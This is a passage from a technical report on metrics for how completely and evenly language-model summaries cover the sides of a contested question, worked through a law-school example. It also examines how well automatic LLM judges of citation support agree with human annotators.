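They also compared the scores with two legal experts' ratings of 87 summaries. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.54 for ROUGE-1, but in a sample of that size the difference could be due to chance. The better reason to use the method is that it shows which facts are missing.

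The score also doesn't penalise padding. In a separate check on 100 legal summaries, two of the Qwen models each included 64% of the important facts, but those facts made up 88% of the larger model's summaries and only 63% of the smaller one's.

### How DebateQA scores an answer

Xu and colleagues check how well an answer covers the viewpoints they collected for each question. They give a small language model the answer followed by "Please restate." and measure how well it predicts the text of each viewpoint. The text is easier to predict if the answer already contains the viewpoint, so they don't need to ask a judge whether each one is present.

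The measure of prediction is perplexity. For a viewpoint of N tokens (words or parts of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the answer, the instruction and the viewpoint's earlier tokens))

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and perfect prediction would give the minimum of 1. Lower scores are therefore better, although the metric is called "Perspective Diversity". The published formula adds up the perplexities of all the viewpoints, but the reported scores must be averages. Questions have about 3.7 viewpoints on average, and each viewpoint adds at least 1, so the sums would average at least 3.7, but GPT-4o scored 3.07.

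The method needs little compute, and its rankings agree well with human judgments. Three annotators compared five models' answers to 100 questions, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with the metric's when the small model was GPT-2, a 2019 model. When GPT-4o scored the answers directly, the correlation with the annotators' rankings was 0.71. But the annotators were judging overall quality, including the evidence for each view, so their agreement with the metric is only indirect support for the claim that it measures coverage.

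Answer length affects the score considerably. GPT-4o's answers averaged 434 tokens and scored 3.07, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 199 tokens and scored 4.63. The gap in scores narrowed when Xu and colleagues asked for answers of equal length. Perplexity also can't show whether an answer endorses a viewpoint or mentions it only to reject it, since either would make the text easier to predict.

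A fixed list of viewpoints will miss some. One model's answer on whether animals deserve legal protections included the point that legal personality could make animal populations harder to manage. This point received no credit because it was not on the list. Such omissions seem fairly rare. Xu and colleagues checked six models' answers and found important unlisted viewpoints in 3% to 9% of them.

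### Length, weights and overlapping sources

The law school summary has six sentences, so at one key point per sentence it could cover at most six of the eleven. It covers five, which is close to that limit but less than half of the full list. Evaluators should give every system the same length limit and report how many key points a good summary of that length could cover, perhaps by having a person write one.

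Minor points are a harder problem because, with equal weights, a summary gains as much from mentioning the stress of legal work as from mentioning the risk of heavy debt. Weighting each point by the number of documents that make it brings back the 67% and the double counting. A better solution is to have people rate the importance of each point before they see any summaries, as the annotators of the graphics articles did, and to report coverage of major and minor points separately.

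When sources overlap, a summary can cover every key point without citing every document. Documents 1, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 together contain all eleven key points, so a summary citing only these could include them all with a document coverage of 0.7.

Chance and presentation partly determine which of several overlapping documents a model cites. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied pairs of web pages that supported the same fact. When they had GPT-5.4 answer again from the same search results, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page at all changed. Rewriting a page with headings and lists, without changing its facts, increased its citations by an average of 0.5 per answer. The study used everyday factual questions, but document coverage depends on the same citation decisions, so an evaluator should average it over several summaries of the same documents.

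Full coverage is sometimes the wrong aim. A reader with only a minute needs the strongest arguments on each side, and a 200-page collection will contain many others that should be left out. Some points are false or too weak to repeat, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding a wide range of views can lend such points credibility. The evaluator can instead make a shorter list of points that a good summary should include, have people on both sides review it, and measure coverage of that list alone.

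## Measuring balance between the sides

The law school summary cites four of the six favourable documents but only one of the four critical ones. A balance score compares this four-to-one split with a target. The target is an even split for equal balance and the documents' own six-to-four split for proportional balance.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Balepur and colleagues use Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. The calculation has four steps:

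1. For each side, divide its share of the cited documents by its target share.
2. Take the natural logarithm of the result. This is positive if the side has more than its target, negative if it has less, and zero if it has exactly its target.
3. Multiply the logarithm by the side's share of the cited documents.
4. Add the results for the two sides.

With p for a side's share of the cited documents and q for its target share,

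KL = p(yes) × ln(p(yes) / q(yes)) + p(no) × ln(p(no) / q(no))

A side with no citations adds 0. The total is 0 if the two splits match and positive if they don't.

The score also measures the average evidence per citation against the belief that the model treats the sides equally. Four favourable citations and one critical one are 2.62 times as likely from a model that picks favourable documents 80% of the time as from one that picks them half the time. The natural logarithm of 2.62 is 0.963, and dividing by the five citations gives 0.193, the KL divergence of an 80/20 split from an even one.

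| Split of cited documents | 50/50 | 60/40 | 70/30 | 80/20 | 90/10 | 100/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from an even split | 0 | 0.020 | 0.082 | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.693 |

The score rises faster as the split becomes more one-sided, so going from 90/10 to 100/0 adds more than going from 50/50 to 80/20. Papers should state which logarithm they use, because base 2 gives scores 1.44 times as large as the natural logarithm does.

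### The two balance scores

For the whole law school summary, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2:

equal balance = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193

proportional balance = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.092

Lower is better for both. Balepur and colleagues also score each topic paragraph, because a summary can be balanced overall even if each paragraph is one-sided.

| Documents counted | Yes / no | Equal balance | Proportional balance |
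|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 4 / 1 | 0.193 | 0.092 |
| Paragraph A (careers) | 3 / 0 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Paragraph B (cost) | 2 / 1 | 0.057 | 0.009 |
| Mean of the two paragraphs | | 0.375 | 0.260 |
| Whole summary, without unsupported citations | 3 / 0 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| All ten documents cited | 6 / 4 | 0.020 | 0 |

The paragraph scores are worse because paragraph A cites no critic. Paragraph B cites three documents, which can't be split evenly between the two sides, so its equal-balance score is the best possible for that number.

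Real summaries can also be more balanced as a whole than in their individual paragraphs, and readers notice. When Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-4 all the ConflictingQA documents in one prompt and asked for five paragraphs, its equal-balance score (lower is more balanced) was 0.204 for whole summaries and 0.462 for paragraphs. If these scores use natural logarithms, paragraphs would average 0.462 if two-thirds of them cited only one side and the rest cited both sides equally. In their user study, people rated the balance of such summaries from this dataset 3.54 out of 5, but rated the balance of single paragraphs only 2.65.

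Removing the unsupported citations leaves only favourable documents and raises the equal-balance score to its maximum, so evaluators should at least report the score with and without those citations.

The last row of the table shows a conflict between two aims. A summary that cites all ten documents has full coverage and perfect proportional balance, but its equal balance is 0.020. To get that to zero, it would have to leave out two favourable documents, which lowers coverage to 0.8. The conflict is mild here but grows as the documents become more uneven. In ConflictingQA, where the larger side has 65% of the documents on average, a system that cited everything would score at least 0.046. (For one version of their system, which cited 96% of those documents, Balepur and colleagues list a "fairness" of 0.02. This is probably a proportional-balance score with the wrong label, because the scores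 listed beside it for their standard system match the proportional ones in their main results.)

The scores have three other weaknesses.

- Equal balance has no direction. Four critical documents and one favourable one would also score 0.193, so evaluators need to report which side had more.
- Proportional balance treats the two sides differently. A summary that cites only favourable documents scores 0.511, while one that cites only critical documents scores 0.916. Omitting the smaller side costs less, although the smaller side is probably the one that readers are least likely to find by themselves.
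- Both scores depend on the stance of the documents, whatever the sentences say. Document 9 opposes law school but supports sentence A1 on earnings, and document 8 supports B1 on scholarships. Adding those two citations would change the split to four to three and the equal-balance score from 0.193 to 0.010, without altering a word of the text.

Counting sentences by stance avoids the last problem. With five yes sentences and one no sentence, the law school summary scores 0.243 on equal balance and 0.128 on proportional balance. The method requires labeling every sentence's stance, which introduces errors, but a large gap between the two versions of the score is a useful warning.

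### Four measures based on shares of the text

Zhang and colleagues measure proportional balance in words rather than documents, and their method works for any number of groups. Let x be a group's share of the source text and y its share of the summary. The group's shortfall is x − y, or 0 if y is at least x. The example below assumes that all documents are the same length and all sentences are the same length, so the critics have x = 0.4 and y = 1/6.

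| Measure | Definition | Law school summary |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Unfair Rate | 1 if any group has y < τx, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Unfair Error Rate | Mean shortfall across the groups | 0.117 |
| Area Under Curve | Average of the Binary Unfair Rate as τ goes from 0 to 1 | 0.583 |
| Second-Order Fairness | Mean distance of the groups' shortfalls from the average shortfall | 0.117 |

The tolerance τ sets what fraction of its share a group must receive. Zhang and colleagues use 0.8, so the critics need 32% of the summary (0.8 × 0.4) but have 17%. Zhang and colleagues recommend a value at least this high for political opinions and a lower one for everyday uses such as product reviews. The Area Under Curve removes the need to choose a value because it covers every τ from 0 to 1. The law school summary fails whenever τ is above 0.417, which is 58.3% of that range.

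Second-Order Fairness is meant to show whether some groups lose out more than others. But with two groups, only one can fall short in any summary, so the formula gives the same number as the Unfair Error Rate. The published figures for the two measures differ widely on two-group data (7.53 and 0.17 in one case), so Zhang and colleagues must have averaged each group's shortfall over many summaries before comparing the groups. Anyone who uses Second-Order Fairness for yes/no questions should do the same.

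The main difficulty in measuring balance is deciding which group's text each part of the summary came from. The simplest method looks up every word of the summary in the sources and credits each group that used it. Two other methods use language models to compare the summary with each group's text. Word matching works poorly for debates because both sides use words such as "tuition" and "career". Both sides get credit for these words, so a slanted summary looks more balanced than it is.

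Zhang and colleagues tested nine models from 2022 and 2023 and found that most of their summaries underrepresented somebody. These are GPT-4's results, averaged over the three matching methods:

| Source material | Groups | Binary Unfair Rate | Unfair Error Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 3 sentiments | 39% | 3.7% |
| Tweets about the drug Claritin | 2 genders | 66% | 9.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 5 ratings | 75% | 5.5% |
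| Tweets about the 2016 US election | 3 political positions | 80% | 7.0% |
| Public debates | 2 to 10 speakers | 88% | 6.9% |
| US Supreme Court arguments | 3 to 10 speakers | 97% | 4.6% |

Which dataset looks worst depends on the measure. Almost every Supreme Court summary is "unfair" on the binary test, but the average shortfall, or error rate, is less than half that for the Claritin tweets. A summary fails the binary test if a single group falls short, which becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. The error rate divides the total shortfall by the number of groups. Neither measure can therefore be compared between datasets with different numbers of groups.

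Zhang and colleagues also conclude that human-written reference summaries were less fair than GPT-3.5's, but this result depends on the matching method. For Yelp reviews, word matching rates 68% of the human summaries and 21% of GPT-3.5's as unfair. With BARTScore, the method whose estimates they adjusted to match human judgements, the figures are 56% for the human summaries and 64% for GPT-3.5's.

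Adding a definition of fairness to GPT-3.5's prompt lowered the Binary Unfair Rate from 72.7% to 67.0% for the election tweets and from 51.1% to 47.5% for the Claritin tweets, but barely changed it for Yelp. There were fewer unfair summaries in the Claritin test, but they favoured one gender more consistently, and Second-Order Fairness worsened from 0.17 to 0.98. Three-sentence summaries were fairer than shorter or longer ones.

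### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

Li and colleagues object that proportional measures reward repetition. In their example, two-thirds of a product's reviews are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the negative third make four different points. A summary would have to repeat itself to give the positive reviews two-thirds of its space. Li and colleagues instead check whether documents on each side are equally likely to be covered. One sentence can cover many documents, so a summary needs to state a popular point only once.

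To calculate Equal Coverage, they split the summary into simple statements and use an entailment classifier to estimate the probability that each document supports each statement. Then:

coverage of a side = average probability over all pairs of a statement and a document from that side

Equal Coverage = average over the sides of |coverage of the side − coverage of all documents|

The support table for the law school summary allows a rough calculation of Equal Coverage, scoring each document-sentence pair 1 for support and 0 for none. The favourable documents support the sentence in 10 of 36 pairs (0.278), the critical documents in 2 of 24 (0.083), and all documents together in 12 of 60 (0.200). The two sides differ from the overall figure by 0.078 and 0.117. Equal Coverage is the average of these differences, 0.097, where 0 would be perfect.

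This example also shows a weakness of Equal Coverage. On questions where the sides agree about many facts, it can be low even when one side's case is missing from the summary. Here, the critics' two supported pairs are document 9 with the sentence on earnings and document 8 with the sentence on scholarships. Both sentences favor law school, so the critics get credit for coverage even though the summary includes none of their criticisms accurately.

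An average of Equal Coverage over many summaries can't show whether a system consistently leans one way, because the formula removes the sign of each difference. Suppose a system leans towards yes by 0.097 on the law school question and towards no by 0.097 on a second question, where the documents split four to six. Its average is 0.097. A system that leans towards yes by 0.097 on both questions has the same average, even though it pushes its users towards yes each time.

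Coverage Parity distinguishes the two systems by averaging signed differences before taking absolute values. For each document, it subtracts the average coverage of all documents for the same question from that document's coverage. It averages these differences separately over all the yes documents and all the no documents in the dataset, then takes the mean of the two absolute values. The system that leans both ways scores 0, and the one that always leans the same way scores 0.093. The signs of the two averages show which side a system favours.

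A slight lean in one summary means little, since any short text has to favour one side slightly and some details are due to chance. If the same lean appears in hundreds of summaries, chance is a poor explanation. Evaluators therefore need Coverage Parity to detect bias that is only identifiable across many summaries, and Equal Coverage to detect individual summaries that slant in opposite directions and cancel out on average.

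Li and colleagues applied both measures to 13 models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 sets of documents from each of five datasets. Gemma 2 27B did best overall on Equal Coverage, and Llama 2 70B did best on Coverage Parity. Li and colleagues name Claude 3 Sonnet as the fairest model, and it has the best average of the two overall scores, though it ranks first on neither measure.

The direction of the bias depended on the type of document. All 13 models overrepresented left-leaning tweets, but most overrepresented right-leaning news articles. All 13 also overrepresented tweets that supported their target and news articles that opposed their target. Most overrepresented negative Amazon reviews. A test on one type of document therefore can't show that a model leans left or right in general.

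On the Amazon reviews, nearly all the models also favoured whichever sentiment was more common in the input. If most questions in a test set have a yes majority, such a model will seem biased towards yes. Li and colleagues avoided this by including equal numbers of document sets dominated by each side, and anyone using Coverage Parity should do the same.

The evidence that people prefer Equal Coverage is weak. Li and colleagues chose 25 summaries of Amazon reviews on which Equal Coverage and a proportional measure gave different results. Annotators' ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and the proportional measure in 8. Li and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but tossing a coin 25 times gives a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

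### One-sided and overconfident answers

The *DeepTRACE* audit uses a much simpler test. A model labels every statement in an answer as pro, con or neutral towards the position that the question implies. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues then define:

one-sided answer = 0 if the answer contains at least one pro and at least one con statement, otherwise 1

overconfident answer = 1 if the answer is one-sided and has a confidence score of 5 out of 5, otherwise 0

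A judge model assigns the confidence score based on the answer's tone. On 100 answers, its scores correlated at 0.72 with those of two human annotators.

The law school summary passes the one-sided test because it needs only one opposing statement. Five of its six sentences argue yes, but sentence B3 argues no, and it counts even though it misreports the critics. Since the summary isn't one-sided, it can't count as overconfident either, however certain its tone. Long answers have more chances to pass, because one opposing statement among 140 would be enough.

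Because this test is so easy, a high failure rate is strong evidence of a problem, but passing is only weak evidence that a summary is balanced. Evaluators can learn more from the same labels by also reporting the smaller side's share of the pro and con statements, which is 17% for the law school summary.

The overconfidence rate counts only one-sided answers that score 5 for confidence, so it leaves out those that score 4, which would still sound confident. Copilot's Think Deeper mode had the highest share of one-sided answers among the research systems in the audit, at 94.8%, but its overconfidence rate was zero because none of those answers scored 5.

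### The Objectivity Score

*Super Research* compares the support a report gives each side with a reference level, which makes it the closest of these measures to evidence-weighted balance. Experts and models first map the evidence on a question, and the benchmark uses that map to set reference levels of support, from 0 to 10, for a thesis and its antithesis. An auditor then rates how much support the report gives each of them on the same scale.

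E = |report's support for thesis − reference| + |report's support for antithesis − reference|

Objectivity Score = max(0, 100 − 5E)

Suppose the reference levels are 6 for "law school is worth it" and 4 for "law school is not worth it". A report rated 8 and 2 has an error of 4 and scores 80. A report rated 8 and 6 also scores 80, though it overstates both sides equally and favours neither more than it should. Evaluators should therefore publish the four ratings along with the score.

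The published results are hard to reconcile with the formula. The 12 systems scored between 30 and 37, which implies a total error of about 13, or 6.5 points per side on a 10-point scale. A report rated 5 on both sides can be off by at most 5 points per side, so it can't score below 50. Either every system did much worse than such a report would, or the scores were calculated differently. The second seems more likely, especially as the paper describes scores above 30 as high. A reference level is still a good idea, but these figures shouldn't be used as a benchmark for other systems.

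### What counting misses

A summary with three sentences for law school and three against gets a perfect score for equal balance. It can still favour law school in several ways:

| Feature | How it could favour law school |
|---|---|
| Order | All three favourable sentences come before any criticism |
| Last word | "Students lose three years of pay, but higher earnings make up for it" |
| Strength | The critics' points are about stress, and the risk of heavy debt is missing |
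| Tone | Supporters "have shown" things, while critics "complain" |
| Loaded terms | Tuition is "an investment in your future" |

Order matters because people tend to give more weight to what they read first or most recently. The law school summary opens both paragraphs with a favourable sentence and ends the second with criticism. Neither fact means much alone, but over a few hundred paragraphs an evaluator can count how often each side comes first and last, and compare the results with 50%. Sentences that state an argument and then rebut it need a separate count, because their stance may be labelled as criticism.

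*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measures how often summaries change the tone of their source. GPT-4o mini labels each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the paper reports the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's. Across four models, this share was 22% to 26% for news interviews and 15% to 35% for Amazon reviews. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. In the interviews, for example, 9% to 13% of summaries turned a negative source neutral, but at most 0.7% turned a negative source positive.

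An evaluator should compare a summary's tone with that of its sources separately for each side of the debate. A single tone label for the whole debate would hide the most important case, in which the summary softens the critics' tone but keeps the supporters' enthusiasm. Softening isn't always a fault, since readers may want a neutral report of an angry essay, but it should affect both sides alike.

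Alessa and colleagues also score whether a summary relies too heavily on the start of its source. They split the source into thirds and measure how similar each third is in meaning to the summary, on a scale where 1 is identical. They count a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third is more than 0.05 above its similarity to the middle third. Between 4% and 8% of summaries met this threshold. Such a bias could matter for an essay that praises law school before turning against it, because the summary could underplay the criticism. But the score measures which parts of the source the model used, not the order of points in the summary. Many writers also put their main point first, so a summary may have good reason to draw more on the start.

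Loaded wording is harder to define. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, call a summary "framed" if it presents events through a recognisable interpretation, whether by emphasis, omission, evaluative words or assigning blame. In one example, a BBC story covers a study of meat products in South Africa. According to the human summary, the study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages, whereas a model's summary described a "growing scandal".

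Three GPT models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries was framed. An expert in linguistics also labelled 320 of them, consulting a second expert when unsure, and the agreement with the models' majority was 0.616 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect). The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had called framed and in 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi use these figures to correct the results:

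framing rate = 0.778 × share called framed + 0.163 × share called not framed

If the models label 40 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is 41%. The corrected rate can never be below 16.3% or above 77.8%. The correction also assumes that the models' votes are equally reliable for every system. If a system rarely frames anything, fewer than 16.3% of its summaries labeled "not framed" would really be framed, so the formula would overstate its rate.

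Human writers framed about 53% of political summaries and 31% of those on health and science. Many of the larger models among the 27 systems tested, including GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded both figures. Models trained further on the BBC summaries framed less than their original versions. Each summary covered a single news article, and the measure doesn't show which side the framing helps. To evaluate summaries of a contested question, an evaluator would need to add a request to the prompt to identify that side.

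Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, measure which side summaries lean towards. They had four models summarise 20,344 news articles on five American political issues neutrally, from a Democratic viewpoint and from a Republican one, then trained classifiers to tell the neutral summaries from each partisan kind.

Polarization Index = accuracy at telling Democratic from neutral − accuracy at telling Republican from neutral

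A negative value means the neutral summaries are harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones. The average was negative on all five issues, from −2.1 points on LGBTQ+ rights to −3.6 on gun control, where the most negative single value was −9.5.

These are small differences from models that are now several generations old, and there is another explanation for them. If a model writes Republican summaries as caricatures, a classifier will identify them easily, even if the neutral summaries are fair. The method would be more convincing if people from each party had written or approved the partisan versions.

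Its vocabulary analysis is easier to reuse. Vijay and colleagues subtract each word's frequency in the Democratic summaries from its frequency in the Republican ones to list terms typical of each side, such as "affordable care" and "personal responsibility" on healthcare. An evaluator could make similar lists from essays for and against law school, have people remove words that are merely about the topic, and count how often each side's terms appear in the summary's own voice. Terms inside quotations or attributed views shouldn't count, since reporting a side in its own words is part of representing it fairly.

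None of these measures covers the strength of the chosen arguments. To check it, supporters and critics can each rate their own side's key points from 1 to 5 before seeing any summary. Suppose the critics give heavy debt 5, scarce scholarships 4, lost pay 4, software 3 and stress 2, an average of 3.6. If a summary includes only software and stress, the critics' average falls to 2.5, so the summary presents a weaker case than they would make themselves. If the supporters' average hardly changes, the summary favours law school, even if each side has the same number of sentences.

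## Testing automatic judges against people

Nearly every score for the law school summary depends on deciding whether a source supports a sentence, which side a sentence takes or whether a key point is present. In a large evaluation, an automatic judge makes most of these decisions, and its mistakes affect the scores. Researchers measure these mistakes by planting known faults in summaries or by having people label some of the same items.

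### Summaries with known faults

Ri and colleagues wanted to know which metrics notice a missing argument and which notice an argument that doesn't belong to the side being summarised. Ordinary summaries don't come with correct scores, so they built their own from PoliSum's articles:

1. Five graduate students each read ten collections of articles arguing one side of a political topic, and highlighted the excerpt that best expressed each article's main argument.
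2. A language model rewrote every excerpt as a one-sentence key point.
3. The model also reversed some key points to make false ones. Key points from the opposing side served as a second kind of error.
4. The researchers combined different numbers of correct and false key points into 370 summaries.

This sets the correct scores in advance. For example, if a side has five key points, and a summary states three of them correctly and reverses a fourth, the summary's coverage of that side is 3/5 and its faithfulness is 3/4.

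They then ran twelve metrics on the summaries. The "prompted judge" in the table is Mistral 7B, a small open model. It read the articles and the summary and gave a score from 1 to 5. UniEval and MiniCheck, like AlignScore, are specialised models that check a text against its source. The correlation shows how closely a metric's ranking of all the summaries follows the true ranking. The win rate is the share of pairs of summaries of the same articles in which the metric scores the better summary higher.

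| Property | Metric | Correlation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Prompted judge | 0.71 | 74% |
| Coverage | BERTScore, recall | 0.53 | 82% |
| Coverage | ROUGE-L, recall | 0.47 | 78% |
| Coverage | BLEURT | 0.09 | 53% |
| Faithfulness | Prompted judge | 0.71 | 54% |
| Faithfulness | AlignScore | 0.65 | 77% |
| Faithfulness | UniEval | 0.63 | 77% |
| Faithfulness | MiniCheck | 0.58 | 75% |
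| Faithfulness | BERTScore, precision | 0.37 | 66% |
| Faithfulness | ROUGE-L, precision | 0.33 | 71% |
| Faithfulness | FineSurE | 0.08 | 22% |
| Faithfulness | SummaC | −0.02 | 32% |

The planted errors are obvious because a reversed argument directly contradicts its source. A metric that scores well on them could still miss the condition that sentence B3 leaves out.

### Why the best correlation can go with a poor win rate

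For faithfulness, the prompted judge has the highest correlation (0.706) but picks the better summary only 53.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. AlignScore has a lower correlation (0.650) but picks the better summary 77.3% of the time.

A judge with a five-point scale can produce this pattern by giving many summaries the same score. Take two summaries each of two collections of articles:

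| Summary | True faithfulness | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, summary 1 | 100% | 5 |
| First collection, summary 2 | 80% | 5 |
| Second collection, summary 1 | 40% | 2 |
| Second collection, summary 2 | 20% | 2 |

The judge separates the good summaries from the bad ones, so the correlation is 0.89. But it never picks the better summary of the same articles, so its win rate is zero if ties count as failures. In a second comparison, Ri and colleagues tried seven models as the faithfulness judge. Llama 3.3 70B had the best correlation, 0.735, but its win rate was 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties would also explain this result.

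Larger models didn't solve the problem. The best win rate among the seven was 59%, from Qwen2.5 32B. (Mistral 7B's own figures are a little lower in this comparison than in the main results, at 0.65 and 50%.)

I suspect the prompt is part of the cause. Under it, the judge has to check for omitted arguments and give the top mark only to summaries that include all the main ones, which measures coverage rather than faithfulness. For four of the seven models, the faithfulness scores followed true coverage more closely than true faithfulness. I would remove those instructions before reusing the prompt.

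Someone choosing between two drafts on the same question needs a good win rate. Correlation is more relevant for sorting a large, mixed collection of summaries into better and worse, although part of the correlation may come from differences between topics.

### How often judges and people agree on support

In several evaluations, people checked a judge's labels on real output. Balepur and colleagues labelled 200 citations themselves without seeing the verdicts of their judge, GPT-3.5. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues hired two annotators to check GPT-5's verdicts in their *DeepTRACE* audit.

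The largest comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained assessors on answers from 45 systems. Both judged whether the first citation in each sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all.

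Three papers from 2026 report smaller checks. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, researchers judged claims from long answers. In *Verified Misguidance*, three annotators checked 200 examples for each of five kinds of label. In *LegalCiteTrust*, a legal expert checked citations in Chinese legal reports.

| Comparison | What people labelled | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 200 citations, accurate or not | 87% |
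| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 100 pairs of statement and source | Correlation of 0.62 |
| Thakur and colleagues | 6,742 pairs of sentence and source, three levels | 56% |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether the citation supports the claim | 75% |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether the claim has full support | 69% |
| *Verified Misguidance* | Five kinds of label | Kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 |
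| *LegalCiteTrust* | Existence, fidelity and applicability of citations | Kappa of 0.82 |

These figures can't be ranked against each other, because plain agreement depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is. If 95% of a system's citations are accurate, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

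Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026), a judge matched people on 86.7% of answer labels, but the kappa was only 0.50, which implies about 73% agreement by chance. Balepur and colleagues used equal numbers of accepted and rejected citations, so chance agreement would be 50% and their 87% agreement is equivalent to a kappa of 0.74. Based on the label counts published by Thakur and colleagues, chance agreement would be 34%, so their 56% agreement is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.33.

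Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' correlation of 0.62 is harder to convert into a rate of agreement. It would correspond to 81% agreement if half the pairs had support and the judge erred equally often in both directions. With 100 checks, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.48 and 0.73.

Their other check, on how confident an answer sounds, found a correlation of 0.72 between the judge's scores and people's. But correlation ignores a constant difference. A judge that scored every answer one point below people would have a perfect correlation and would never give a 5. Since an answer counts as "overconfident" only if it scores 5, a good correlation doesn't validate the published overconfidence rates.

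Scoring rules can also hide disagreement. In *LegalCiteTrust*, kappa rises from 0.82 to 0.87 when labels are converted to scores, because some labels, such as "minor omission" and "consistent", have the same score. A "minor omission" may be a missing condition like the one in sentence B3, so the lower figure is more informative.

Newer judges still do poorly on difficult cases. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Six models supplied the benchmark's labels, and a person decided the 378 cases on which they disagreed. On whether the source supported the claim, each labelling model matched the person in only 43% to 67% of those cases. These were the hardest cases in the benchmark, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the models judge ordinary citations. Claude Opus 4.6 led on the full benchmark,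 where most labels came from agreement among models, but GPT-5.4-mini led on the cases the person had decided. A judge can score well on a benchmark labelled by models by making the same mistakes as those models.

### Judges accept more than people do

When automatic judges and people disagree about whether a source supports a claim, the judge usually gives the higher rating. In the TREC comparison, people found no support in 35% of cases, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 85% of the disagreements were over claims that the judge rated as fully supported and the researchers did not.

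This matters less if the aim is only to rank systems. Thakur and colleagues found rank correlations (Kendall's tau) above 0.79 between GPT-4o's scores for the systems and people's scores, which means that the two agreed on the order of roughly nine in ten pairs of systems.

The tenth pair can be badly wrong. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, repeated the comparison with a newer open model, GPT-OSS 120B. They counted full support as 1 and partial support as 0.5, and averaged over each system's citations. The judge again ranked systems much as people did and scored almost all of them higher, but by very different amounts:

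| System | Score from people | Score from the judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nugget-generation | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| gpt41 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

People put the second system well ahead of the third, and the judge reversed them.

### Correcting a reported score

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a reported score is close to the truth. Balepur and colleagues report that 98.5% of the citations in one set of their system's summaries are accurate. They checked 100 citations the judge had accepted and 100 it had rejected, and found 87% agreement, which means 26 disagreements.

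The two halves of that sample deserve very different weights. The judge accepted 98.5% of the citations in the evaluation, so its error rate on accepted citations matters about 66 times as much as its error rate on rejected ones. Let r be the share of citations that the judge accepts, a the share of accepted citations that really are accurate, and b the share of rejected citations that really are accurate. Then:

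true accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

| Where the 26 disagreements fall | a | b | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 in each half | 0.87 | 0.13 | 86% |
| All among accepted citations | 0.74 | 0 | 73% |
| All among rejected citations | 1 | 0.26 | 99% |

Balepur and colleagues give only the overall agreement, so these estimates are this report's calculations from their counts. With an even split, the small sample still leaves a range of about 79% to 92%. Judges are generally lenient, which suggests that the true figure is more likely below 86% than above it, but the evidence of leniency comes from other judges and other material.

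The same weighting applies to *LLMpedia* (2026), in which a model writes an encyclopedia and a judge checks its claims. A human expert reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts, 33 each of "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", and labelled 37 of the claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. The paper concludes that the judge's errors largely cancel out. They do in this evenly divided sample, but in the full collection the judge found about 68% of claims true, so its errors on those claims count for more and may not cancel.

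Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that starts from people's labels instead of the judge's. Let q₁ be the share of truly accurate citations that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of truly inaccurate ones that it rejects:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Take a judge with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.80. A reported accuracy of 65% becomes 60%, and a reported 90% becomes 93%. The correction can therefore go either way, and a lenient judge doesn't always overstate the score. With 100 labelled citations of each kind, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of roughly six points either way in both cases, before counting the error from a limited number of test citations. (The earlier correction for stance labels is the same formula with both rates at 80%.)

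It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula. Using 0.87 for both rates for Balepur and colleagues gives a "true accuracy" of 116%. Their sample shows how often the judge's verdicts are right, but the formula requires separate rates for how often the judge is right about citations that people have already found to be good and about those they have found to be bad.

### Errors that differ between the sides

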